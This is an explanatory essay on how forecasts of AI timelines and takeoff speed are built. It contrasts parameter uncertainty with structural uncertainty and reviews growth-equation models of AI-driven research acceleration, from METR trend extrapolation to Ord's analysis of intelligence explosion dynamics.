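# Eliciting alternative model structures from experts for AI timeline and takeoff forecasts

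## Parameters, structure and expert elicitation

Eliciting alternative model structures means asking experts for rival accounts of how some part of the world works, and turning each account into a separate model. More commonly, analysts ask experts only for numbers, which they then put into equations they have already chosen. The difference matters for forecasts of advanced AI because many of them come from quantitative models, and the date a model produces depends on its equations as well as its numbers.

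A timeline model forecasts the date at which AI reaches a stated capability. It uses a measure of present capability, an account of how fast that capability or something driving it (such as spending on chips) is growing, and a threshold to produce a date or, more often, a probability for each date. A takeoff model forecasts how fast AI improves once it does much of the work of AI research. Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, for instance, uses the rate at which AI can substitute for human researchers, the fall in hardware costs and the gains in training efficiency to produce a distribution over the time from human-level AI to substantially superhuman systems. This description of Davidson's model comes from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and human researchers checked.

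### A toy model

Suppose somebody scores AI capability on an index. The best system today scores 40, the score rises by 10 points a year, and the milestone of interest lies at 100. There are 60 points to go, so the milestone is six years away. In general

T = (K − C) / g

where T is the waiting time in years, C is today's score, K is the threshold and g is the yearly gain. This is a complete timeline model, if a crude one. With a rule for what happens beyond 100 it becomes a takeoff model too. If AI researchers then raise the yearly gain from 10 points to 50, the climb from 100 to 200 takes two years instead of ten.

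A parameter is a number inside a model whose value can vary while the equations stay the same. Here g and K are parameters. *Defining Uncertainty* (Walker, Harremoës and colleagues, 2003) distinguishes parameters known exactly, such as π, from calibrated ones, which the modeller sets by making the model's output match past data. The growth rate of AI capability is a calibrated parameter. A forecaster who cannot decide whether g is 8 or 12 is uncertain about a parameter, and the effect on the forecast is easy to work out. The milestone is 7.5 years away if g is 8 and 5 years away if g is 12.

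Model structure is the choice of variables, causal links, equations and boundaries that stays fixed while the parameters vary. The toy model's structure includes the strong assumption that every year brings the same gain. Someone else might think gains compound at 25% a year, or that each year's gain is a fifth smaller than the last.

| Years from now | Constant gain | Compounding gain | Shrinking gain |
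|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 60 | 62.5 | 58 |
| 4 | 80 | 97.7 | 69.5 |
| 6 | 100 | 152.6 | 76.9 |
| Passes 100 | after 6 years | after about 4.1 years | never |

All three structures start at 40 and reach 50 a year later, so a year of data cannot tell them apart. Under the third, however, the score never reaches the milestone, because the gains total at most 50 points and the score levels off at 90. Knowing the first year's gain more precisely would not show which structure is right. This uncertainty about which model structure describes the world well enough for the question asked is called structural uncertainty. Whether a structure is good enough depends on the question, and any of the three would do for a forecast one year ahead. Walker and colleagues also point out that none of the proposed models may adequately describe the real system.

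A choice between structures can sometimes be turned into a choice of parameter value. An analyst who has seen the table can write a more general model in which each year's gain is q times the previous year's. Setting q to 1, 1.25 or 0.8 reproduces the three columns. But somebody had to think of q first, and the more general model still can't produce, say, a long plateau followed by a jump. Walker and colleagues also warn that a model with many parameters may match its calibration data very closely while those data hold too little information to determine the parameters, which leaves its forecasts no more certain than before.

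Growth rates also differ from model structures in that they lie on a scale, along which an expert can spread probability. Specialists disagree about whether probabilities can be applied to structures. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, who write on decisions under deep uncertainty, count model structure among the uncertainties that cannot be treated with probabilities at all. The 2003 paper, however, allows a statistical treatment of structure when someone can describe its deviation from the truth in statistical terms.

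### Four levels of structural choice

Walker and colleagues list many parts of a model that structural uncertainty can affect, including the definitions of variables, the equations and the system boundary. Sorting these parts into four levels is convenient for AI forecasts.

*What is measured.* The toy model assumed an index. The forecasting group AI Futures chose a specific milestone: an AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. The group's original model estimated when this would happen from measurements of time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Another modeller might track revenue or the computing power used in training. The choice of target can change the forecast a lot. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers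 that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These are survey answers, not model outputs, and part of the gap may come from the wording of the questions, but a modeller still has to choose between such targets before writing any equations.

Models can differ in *which causes they include*. In the toy model, capability rises with time alone. A rival model might make the yearly gain depend on chips, researchers, data, or the help that AI itself gives to research. Leaving out a cause can do serious harm. *Eliciting Model Structures for Multivariate Probabilistic Risk Analysis* (Burgman, Layman and French, 2021) describes how British modellers advised early in the COVID-19 pandemic that "cocooning" would reduce deaths. Their models did not reflect how care homes work, and left out the risk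 from agency staff who moved between homes. More than 20,000 people in care homes later died of the virus. Nobody can say how many of them a better model would have saved, but one of the modellers said afterwards that plenty of people could have supplied the missing link if asked.

*Which functional form links them.* A functional form is the type of equation that connects two quantities, such as a straight line, an exponential or a power law. The columns of the table differ only at this level and otherwise use the same index and the same single cause. The levels are not independent, because the choice of measure rules out some equations. A benchmark score in per cent, for example, cannot rise in a straight line for ever because it stops at 100, whereas a time horizon has no such ceiling.

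*The model's boundary.* In the toy model, the yearly gain g is an input, so if investors lose interest or there are too few power stations, the analyst has to lower it by hand. A modeller who drew the boundary wider would include the investors, who watch capability rise and decide what to spend next, and the model would then compute g. The boundary also determines what the forecast covers. A model of the laboratory alone can forecast when a technical capability will arrive, but not how it will spread through the economy.

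### Input sampling

Analysts usually run a model many times with sampled values for its parameters, a method called input sampling or Monte Carlo simulation.

1. The analyst replaces each uncertain parameter with a probability distribution. For the toy, let the yearly gain have a median of 10 points, with a one-in-ten chance that it is below 6 and a one-in-ten chance that it is above 15.
2. A computer draws one value from each distribution. If two parameters tend to move together, the analyst has to build that into the draws.
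3. The computer solves the equations with those values and records the result. A gain of 12 gives 5 years, a gain of 8 gives 7.5.
4. It repeats the drawing and solving, usually thousands of times.
5. The analyst puts the recorded dates in order and reads off the percentiles.

The toy model can be worked out without a computer because a higher gain always means an earlier date. The forecast has a median of six years, with a one-in-ten chance of arrival within four years and a one-in-ten chance of a wait longer than ten. This spread describes the uncertainty about g well, but it is conditional on the equation, which was the same in every run. An analyst who looks only at this kind of spread assumes, as Walker and colleagues put it, that the functional relationships in the model are "reasonably good descriptions" of the thing modelled.

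### Ordinary expert elicitation

The analyst can estimate the distributions in step 1 from data where good data exist, and otherwise asks people. Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for obtaining judgements from experts in a usable form. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, say it is used when data are absent or uninformative and somebody must still make a critical decision. Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Prior knowledge elicitation*, describe an expert who knows the subject and an analyst who runs the process and often does the computation that turns the expert's answers into a probability distribution.

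The procedures that specialists recommend have much in common. A typical one is the IDEA protocol, whose letters stand for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate".

Elicitation begins with the choice of experts, and Methods Blog's *Who to Trust?* (2018) emphasises choosing a diverse group. Burgman and colleagues count anyone as an expert who takes an interest in the problem, understands the questions and has substantive knowledge to contribute. They use this broad definition because well-managed groups routinely make more accurate judgements than individuals with distinguished records.

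Each expert then studies the question alone and privately gives a best estimate and an interval around it. For the toy example, the analyst might ask for the lowest plausible yearly gain, the highest, a best guess, and how sure the expert is that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. The answers are private because people anchor on the first number they hear, and in an open meeting one or two confident people can sway the rest.

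Next, the experts receive feedback showing how their figures compare with those of the others. A facilitator leads a discussion in which they compare reasons and clear up misunderstandings about the question. They then give a second estimate. In the version Hemming describes in *The IDEA protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, this estimate is anonymous, like the first. The experts may keep their original figures and do not have to reach a consensus.

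Finally, the analyst combines the second estimates, most simply by averaging them. Other procedures use group discussion to reach a joint answer, or mix the two approaches. Soares, Colson and colleagues, in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, compare IDEA with four other protocols for use in healthcare decisions.

Structured elicitation can work remotely with dozens of participants. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) recruited 76 participants, randomly assigned them to eight groups, and had them judge 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef, all remotely. The events later took place, so the researchers could compare the judgements with the outcomes. Forecasters of advanced AI cannot yet do this for the event they care about most.

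### The missing procedure for structures

Suppose an analyst asks three experts the toy model's question of how many points the index will gain each year. The question presupposes that the answer is the same every year. An expert who expects compounding growth, and so a gain of 60 points in about 4.1 years, has to convert her forecast into an average and write down 15. The analyst will record her as having a high estimate of g. An expert who expects the score to level off at 90 has a worse problem, because any positive constant gain eventually adds the full 60 points, which he thinks will never happen. He can write down a tiny number, but it will misstate what he believes about next year. The discussion round may well reveal these differences, but the answer sheet has no place to record them, and the average of the three numbers will still go into the constant-gain equation.

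Burgman and colleagues wrote in 2021 that fifty years of research on the psychology of judgement had changed how risk analysts obtain parameters and forecasts of single events, but had hardly changed how they obtain model structures. Individual analysts usually chose these themselves, mostly from experience and habit, with no structured process to check their biases. The paper calls model building "still almost an amateurish art" and notes that it had no formal guidelines and that universities seldom taught it.

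Burgman and colleagues offer suggestive rather than conclusive evidence that this matters. In a 1996 study, Hoffman and Thiessen asked thirteen European research groups to estimate, after the fact, how much radioactive caesium people had in their bodies from the Chernobyl fallout. The groups worked separately from the same data on the plume, air, soil, water and local diets. Burgman and colleagues show the results of two groups. One came close to the typical level for 1987, though with too wide a spread between individuals, and was nearly perfect for 1989. The other was too high for 1987 because it overestimated the caesium in people's food, and too low for 1989 because it wrongly assumed that the soil would be tilled. The food error looks like a wrong number, while the tilling error is closer to a structural one because it is a wrong belief about what happens in the fields. Groups with equal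 training and the same data can therefore still produce different models. The study did not test whether a structured procedure would have caught either mistake.

Parameter elicitation is often informal too. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* describes elicitation in conservation as still largely informal, and Mikkola and colleagues report that statisticians do not routinely use formal elicitation when they set up Bayesian models, which require a starting distribution for every parameter. Structured procedures are routine for parameters only in the sense that an analyst who wants one can choose among several that others have documented and tried. Almost none were available for structures. *Customized Structural Elicitation* (Wilkerson and Smith, 2021) argues that eliciting the structure first is critical to a model's accuracy. Burgman and colleagues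 review promising techniques and sketch how they might fit together, but decline to offer a road map for best practice because there were too few well-documented cases to base one on.

AI forecasting has the same problem and fewer modellers. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues found that the influential models typically came from single teams or individuals, and that little had been invested in alternative approaches. They also found that no outsiders had systematically tried to reproduce the models or test them under other assumptions. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls it essential to consider a range of quantitative models of AI progress, which is possible only if people have built them.

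## How current AI timeline and takeoff models are built

The best-known models of AI progress have much the same parts as the toy model but differ in how much of the growth they explain. They range from simple ones that extend a line through past measurements to elaborate ones that simulate an AI company whose own systems take over more and more of its research.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a convenient guide to the older models. It briefly describes them and reports what some of them forecast with newer data, but it also introduces the group's own model, which competes with them.

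### Extending a benchmark trend

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the time horizon of successive AI models, mainly on coding tasks. Its extrapolation assumes that the horizon keeps doubling at a constant pace, so the waiting time is

T = d × log₂(H\* / H)

where H is today's horizon, H\* is the horizon that matters and d is the time one doubling takes. The logarithm counts the doublings still to come.

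The parameter d combines everything that drives progress into one number, as the yearly gain did in the toy model. The equation also assumes that doublings get neither easier nor harder as the horizon lengthens.

Forecasters still have to choose H\*. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project was unsure whether automating coding would require a horizon of one month or a hundred years, at 80 per cent success. A hundred years is 1,200 times as long as a month, or a little over ten doublings, so with the doubling time of about four months that he saw in recent data, the choice moves the date by about 3.4 years. He also worried that METR would have to stop measuring, because longer tasks cost far more to build and to time with human workers. Forecasters might then be unable to tell a steady exponential trend from a faster one.

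### Anchoring on the brain

An older approach uses the human brain to estimate how much computing power, or compute, human-level AI would need. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg estimated how many operations the brain performs each second and projected when computers would match it. In 1988 Moravec predicted human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Legg both predicted human-level AI in the late 2020s. AI Futures Project considers the method's record surprisingly good, although Moravec's 2010 prediction was wrong.

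Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report instead estimated how much compute it would take to *train* a system like the human brain, giving weight to several different answers. To project when developers would reach that amount, she combined growth in training compute with progress in algorithms, which lets developers do the same with less compute. Multiplying the two gives effective compute. If a company has ten times as many chips and its software is three times as efficient, its effective compute is thirty times larger. Her median date for AI with an impact at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution was 2050. Her model assumes that AI does not contribute to AI research.

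Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) and GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI, keep the brain-based compute requirement and add the missing feedback loop.

1. The modeller splits research on AI software and hardware into many tasks.
2. The modeller estimates how much more effective compute AI needs to do all of these tasks than to do 20 per cent of them.
3. As effective compute rises, AI takes over more tasks. The share of tasks it can do, the compute for running it and the compute for experiments together determine the research input.
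4. A growth equation turns research input into more efficient software.
5. Software efficiency times training compute gives the new level of effective compute, and the loop returns to step 3.

With Davidson's original settings, the Full Takeoff Model put artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do almost everything) in 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed. AI Futures Project reports that updated inputs move the model's median to the late 2020s or early 2030s, and that GATE gives 2034 with its median parameters. The roughly ten-year shift in Davidson's forecast therefore comes from new data, not from a change in the model's structure. AI Futures Project reports no rerun of Cotra's model with updated inputs. The Full Takeoff Model and GATE, which are both later than Cotra's model, also simulate what happens after AI has automated all AI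 research, though their developers do not claim that the models do this well.

### The shared growth equation

The equation in step 4 belongs to a family that economists call semi-endogenous growth models, and goes back to a 1995 model of innovation by Charles Jones. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, write it as

dS/dt = a · R^λ · S^(1 − β)

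The terms are:

- S, the level of AI software. It doubles when the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI, or when some other improvement is worth as much.
- dS/dt, the speed at which software improves.
- R, the research effort, which combines the labour of researchers with the compute for their experiments.
- λ (lambda), the penalty for working in parallel. If λ is 1, twice the effort brings twice the progress. If it is 0.6, twice the effort brings about 1.5 times the progress, because people duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another's results.
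- β (beta), the rate at which improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides by S gives the proportional growth rate, a · R^λ · S^(−β), and the last factor shrinks as software gets better.
- a, a constant that fits the equation to the present rate of progress.

The growth is "endogenous" because research inside the model produces it. It is only "semi-endogenous" because β makes growth fade unless research effort keeps rising, and in ordinary industries the extra people and money for research come from outside the model. Economists have found this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

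AI changes the picture if it can do the research. Davidson and Houlden assume that it does all of it, so that cognitive labour L is proportional to S, and they combine labour with experiment compute C as

R = (bL)^α · (cC)^(1 − α)

where b and c are constants and α is the weight of labour. They hold C fixed. When software doubles, so does labour, and that multiplies the pace of progress by 2^(λα). Meanwhile the remaining improvements have become harder to find, which divides the pace by 2^β. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(β − λα) times as long as the last.

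In Davidson and Houlden's model, each doubling is faster than the one before if r = λα/β is above 1, and slower if it is below 1. Their median assumptions are λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and r = 1.2, which implies β = 0.25. Each doubling then takes about 3 per cent less time than the last. At their lower bound of r = 0.4, with λ and α unchanged, each doubling takes 37 per cent longer than the last.

### Davidson and Houlden's software intelligence explosion

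A software intelligence explosion is a burst of progress in which AI improves AI software without more chips. Eth and Davidson (2025) argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that one could happen. Davidson and Houlden ask how large it would be. Their simulation starts on the day an AI company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI copies that each think 30 times as fast, giving it 900 times as much research labour. They assume that nobody stops to check safety or legal risk.

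In Davidson and Houlden's equations, 900 times the labour speeds up progress by a factor of about 15. Surveys of AI researchers gave factors of 10 to 28, depending on the question. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8, partly because earlier AI systems will already have made the easy improvements. Software has recently doubled about every three months, so the first doubling in the median run, at eight times that pace, takes about eleven days. The pace then depends on r, which falls by a fixed amount with each doubling and reaches zero at a ceiling beyond which software cannot improve, so every run ends in a slowdown. Davidson and Houlden place this ceiling between 6 and 16 factors of ten away, and say the estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork.

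Davidson and Houlden sample the parameters and find about a 60 per cent chance that the explosion compresses at least three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it compresses ten or more. These are years of total progress at the recent rate. They attribute half of that progress to software, so three years of total progress requires six years' worth of software gains. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact figures.

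The derivation of r supports that modesty. It starts from an Epoch estimate for computer vision, where training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the researcher population. Davidson and Houlden then adjust it step by step:

| Reason for the adjustment | r after it |
|---|---|
| Starting point, computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
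| Experiment compute no longer grows | 3 |
| The scale of hardware no longer grows | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software improves | 1.2 |

Each step is reasonable, but several change the estimate by more than the difference between 1.2 and the critical value of 1. Someone who accepted all but one could easily forecast a different kind of future.

The formula for R also assumes that enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips, which is not reflected in the value of r. With α at 0.5, a hundredfold increase in labour multiplies research effort by ten, no matter how little compute each researcher has left. Davidson and Houlden flag this as an important assumption.

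### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, uses one set of formulas for both the path to automated research and what comes after. It has three stages because new dynamics appear when AI passes certain milestones.

The first stage, coding, ends with the automated coder, an AI that a leading company would give up its human software engineers to keep. AI Futures Project starts from METR's trend and a guess at the time horizon such an AI would have, then adjusts for three factors that METR's straight extrapolation leaves out. Compute and staff may grow more slowly as companies run into limits on chips, energy, investment and recruitment. AI may speed up research before it can do all of it. The time horizon may also grow faster than exponentially even without AI's help, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has in effect an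 infinite horizon, so the curve must eventually outpace any exponential.

That last argument depends on how one interprets the measure, and the model lets users choose exponential or subexponential growth instead. With Kokotajlo's other parameters unchanged, exponential growth delays the automated coder by five years, to 2034, although he notes that the recent four-month doubling time would bring the exponential forecast back to 2030.

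The model uses the horizon only to set a target, which it converts into an amount of effective compute. It then simulates how a leading AI company reaches that amount. As effective compute rises, AI can do a growing share of coding tasks, and the company divides its human coders and its compute among them. One coding task is a poor substitute for another, so the tasks that AI cannot yet do limit total coding output. Coding labour and experiment compute together determine how many experiments the company completes. In this structure, unlike Davidson and Houlden's, even unlimited coding labour speeds up research by only a finite factor when the stock of chips is fixed. The modellers are very unsure of this factor, and their 90 per cent interval runs from about 2 to 200.

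*Research taste.* An automated coder can implement any experiment, but someone has to choose which ones to run. AI Futures Project calls this skill research taste, which covers setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The second stage runs from the automated coder to the superhuman AI researcher, an AI that matches the best human researcher's taste and makes all human researchers obsolete. The stage's length depends on how much automated coding speeds up research when experiment compute is scarce, how good AI's taste is at the start, and how fast that taste improves.

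Research effort in the model is taste multiplied by the number of experiments, and it takes the place of R in the growth equation above. The modellers assume that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much out of each experiment as the median researcher. AI's taste rises with effective compute, and AI replaces the researchers whose taste it has surpassed. The company's average taste therefore improves slowly at first, while AI replaces only the weakest researchers, and then faster.

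*Self-improvement.* In the third stage, AI does all the research, and the model projects its progress towards the limits of intelligence. This stage has three main milestones. A superintelligent AI researcher is ahead of the company's best human researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher there. A top-human-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence is ahead of the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last two milestones are approximate because the model tracks ability at AI research and infers general ability from it.

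By this point experiment compute is the constraint, so more coding adds little and research speed depends mostly on taste. AI Futures Project asks whether better taste alone could make each doubling of research speed faster than the last, which it calls a taste-only singularity. This happens if taste doubles more than β times for each doubling of effective compute, that is, if AI's judgement improves faster than good ideas get scarcer. It happens in 38 per cent of the simulations run by Eli Lifland, another of the modellers, but not with his median parameters, under which each doubling would take 20 per cent longer than the one before. Progress to superintelligence can still be fast without it, because the model, unlike Davidson and Houlden's, allows the company to keep adding chips.

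The simulated takeoffs range from ones that take a few months to ones that stall until more compute is available. Lifland's version gives a 26 per cent chance that superintelligence follows the automated coder within a year, and a 43 per cent chance that it follows within three. With all his parameters at their medians, the superhuman coder arrives in December 2031. That milestone comes from the group's earlier AI 2027 timelines model and differs somewhat from the automated coder.

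The model does not treat data separately but assumes that they improve in step with algorithms. It also leaves out AI's contribution to chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Lifland expects data shortages to lengthen timelines a little, but the omitted hardware and economic feedback loops to speed up takeoff.

The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's earlier by a similar amount, partly because they had switched to a newer version of METR's measurements. In August 2026, AI Futures reported slightly shorter timelines again, and somewhat more confidence in them because of better modelling and evidence.

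### Cunningham and colleagues' feedback condition

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out the conditions under which AI progress would keep accelerating even if every outside input, such as human labour and training compute, stayed constant. They call this self-sustaining acceleration and do not forecast a date for it.

They draw AI development as a diagram of boxes and arrows and give each arrow an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1 per cent. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives the strength of the loop, and the loops add up. Their baseline model has two, and acceleration sustains itself if

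e₁ + e₂ × e₃ > 1

Here e₁ is the effect of existing algorithmic efficiency on the discovery of further improvements, e₂ is the effect of AI capabilities on that discovery, and e₃ is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capabilities. They call the product e₂ × e₃ the core feedback loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms.

These elasticities can change. The loop would weaken if AI ran short of human help with the parts of research it cannot do, of data, or of compute for experiments, training or running AI researchers. AI may also be much better at improving some algorithms than others. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half the compute. If AI improves one until it needs almost no compute but cannot improve the other, overall efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts that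 stall unless AI learns to improve the bottleneck.

They also separate the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy, and only the narrow ones have to be in the loop. An AI company's research could therefore accelerate while its systems improved slowly at work whose results are hard to check. In a larger version of the model, AI also raises economic output or company revenue, which pays for more chips and data, but they leave this loop out of the calibration because it is slower.

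For the calibration, they restate the condition as a requirement that the product of three numbers exceed 1. The first is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set this ratio at 1. The second, the response of capabilities to algorithms, is about 6.5, the number of points that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of AI performance. The third is the gain in research effort from one more index point, for which there is almost no direct evidence. To meet the condition, it would have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

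To estimate how far off that is, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 index points since early 2025, when the benefit may have been nil. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which makes the product of the three numbers about 0.6. The engineers' figure is very likely too high, and it covers only human labour, which is one part of research. But 9 per cent is an average over a period in which the benefit was probably rising, so the latest point may be worth more. METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a note on the paper by two of its authors, describes the calibration as very loose and a first draft, and says that a long and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out.

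Newer evidence points towards a stronger loop, though outsiders cannot check much of it. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and found that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI's help with research, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), whose author works at OpenAI, reports that sceptics objected to the redactions and pointed to Anthropic's fast-growing spending on compute. METR had considered compute and rejected it as the explanation. Even if METR is right, the finding covers well-specified tasks, which are closer to Cunningham and colleagues' narrow capabilities than to their broad ones. Anthropic's other inputs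 were also growing, so the finding does not show that the acceleration would continue without them.

### Shared choices and common ancestry

| Model | What is extrapolated | AI's feedback on research | Possible bottlenecks | Left out or treated lightly | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's trend | Time horizon by calendar date | None | None | All separate causes of progress | A date for any chosen horizon |
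| Biological anchors (2020) | Compute and algorithmic progress | None | Training compute | AI's help with research | Median 2050 |
| Full Takeoff Model (2023) and GATE | Compute, software and the share of research tasks AI can do | AI takes over research tasks | Tasks AI cannot do, compute | Progress after full automation | First model 2040, with newer data late 2020s or early 2030s; GATE 2034 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Software gains per doubling of research effort | Better software supplies more AI labour | Fixed compute, scarcer ideas, a ceiling on software | Compute growth, pauses for safety or law | About 60% chance of three years' progress in one |
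| AI Futures Model | Time horizon, compute, staff, research taste | AI automates coding, then taste | Experiment compute, coding tasks AI cannot do | Data, hardware research, wider economy | Automated coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's 2026 median) |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Nothing; past growth rates calibrate a condition | More capable AI finds better algorithms | Labour, compute, data | Economic loops in the calibration | No date; feedback probably below the threshold so far |

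Every model in the table that lets AI contribute to research uses some version of Jones's growth equation, though the terminology differs. In Davidson and Houlden's model, e₁ is 1 − β, e₂ is λα and e₃ is 1. With these values, Cunningham and colleagues' condition becomes 1 − β + λα > 1, which is equivalent to r > 1. The condition for AI Futures Project's taste-only singularity has the same form, with the improvement of taste in place of λα. All three groups ask whether AI's contribution grows faster than ideas get harder to find. Their numbers differ partly because they measure that contribution in different ways and at different stages of automation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it for today's partly automated research, while Davidson and Houlden estimate it for research without humans.

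Several of these models also share authors. Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model and co-wrote the two 2025 papers on the software intelligence explosion. In 2026 he and Houlden published a general theory of such feedback loops with Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek. Cunningham, Halperin and colleagues build on that theory. Some of the data also come from the same source. Davidson and Houlden start from an Epoch estimate to calculate r, and Cunningham and colleagues measure capabilities with Epoch's index. Sarma and colleagues observe that AGI forecasting draws on a narrow set of methods and disciplines, and recommend bringing in econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology, among others.

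Nearly all the models also multiply compute by software efficiency to get effective compute, which treats better algorithms and more chips as interchangeable. They assume that trends stay smooth and that no new kind of AI makes the old measurements irrelevant. Few have separate equations for data, and none has one for politics. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, but they do not include such opposition in their model.

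Agreement between two of these models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between groups that started from different ideas. Kokotajlo thinks disputes about how to model takeoff currently matter more than evidence about parameter values.

One easy way to make a forecast outside this family of models is to extrapolate revenue. AI Futures Project started with the revenue of leading AI companies, which was about $20 billion a year in late 2025 and growing by a factor of 4.1 annually. If that trend continues, revenue reaches $100 trillion, most of the world's output, around the end of 2031. The calculation doesn't use effective compute, a time horizon or a growth equation for research. The forecast is hard to trust because it assumes that revenue can keep multiplying until it is most of the economy, which has not happened in any earlier industry.

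## Why sampling a model's inputs cannot reveal a wrong structure

Davidson and Houlden's model and the AI Futures Model both get their probabilities by sampling parameter values while keeping the equations fixed. If the equations are wrong in a way that no parameter value can correct, every run has the same error, and adding more runs reduces only the sampling noise.

Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) makes it possible to prove that sampling inputs cannot reveal a wrong structure in the growth equations behind takeoff models. Ord, a philosopher, examines how fast AI could improve when AI systems help build their successors, and finds kinds of growth that the usual equation cannot produce, whatever values its inputs take.

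### Growth that no exponent produces

The usual equation is

dA/dt = k · A^r

where A is some measure of AI capability, k is a constant and r sets how strongly capability feeds back into progress. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, growth is slower than that. For any r above 1, growth is faster than exponential and A reaches infinity at a finite date, which Ord calls singular growth. He is not sure that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity, since the equation will presumably stop fitting as AI nears some ceiling. But an equation that heads for infinity gives a very different path on the way there.

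(This r is an exponent, not the r of Davidson and Houlden, though each exceeds 1 exactly when the other does. Their median assumptions imply an exponent of 1.05.)

Suppose an analyst does not know r and samples it uniformly from 0.5 to 2. Two thirds of her draws are above 1, so she reports a two-in-three chance of singular growth. That figure is correct for her equation. But the equation rules out growth that is faster than exponential but stays finite, so she assigns that outcome zero probability without having decided to.

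To see what the equation leaves out, write the growth rate as any function f(A). A small gain in capability takes a time of 1/f(A) per unit gained, so the climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity takes

t\* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

Growth is singular if this integral is finite. It is finite for A^r whenever r is above 1, but infinite for f(A) = A log A, even though A then eventually overtakes every exponential. Ord suggests that such a function could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to log A because they learn a little from one another. He considers this a narrow case, which duplicated work or a growing scarcity of ideas could easily upset.

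Ord's other case is much broader. An AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can contribute anything, and he calls the time this cycle takes the generation time. If the generation time never drops below some positive minimum, only finitely many cycles fit in before any given date. Each cycle adds a finite amount, so A stays finite whatever the exponent. With f(A) = A², for example, the differential equation gives singular growth, while the same rule applied in steps gives double exponential growth, which is extremely fast but not singular.

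Growth can still be singular if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many trips around the loop to fit into a finite period. If each trip takes half as long as the last, even adding the same amount every time is enough. Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops take seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software around it, but these affect a small part of the system and probably run out of improvements soon. Better pretraining takes months, and a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. Once the loop takes time, he expects by default that growth will be faster than exponential but not singular.

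### A worked example

This example uses three model structures for an invented capability index. All three start with a relative growth rate of 1 per year, which would multiply the index by about 2.7 in a year if the rate stayed constant.

- The power law has r = 1.5. After t years the index stands at 1/(1 − t/2)² times its starting value.
- The A log A form starts at A₀ = e, where log A is 1. After t years the index stands at exp(eᵗ − 1) times its starting value.
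- The stepped form uses the power law again, but the index moves only every six months. If x is the multiple reached so far, the next one is x + 0.5 · x^1.5.

| Years from now | Power law, r = 1.5 | A log A | Power law in half-year steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| 1.5 | 16 | 33 | 4.3 |
| 2 | infinite | 595 | 8.8 |
| 3 | no value | 194 million | 72 |
| 4 | no value | about 2 × 10²³ | about 4,080 |
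| Passes 1,000 | after 1.94 years | after 2.07 years | in the step ending at year 4 |

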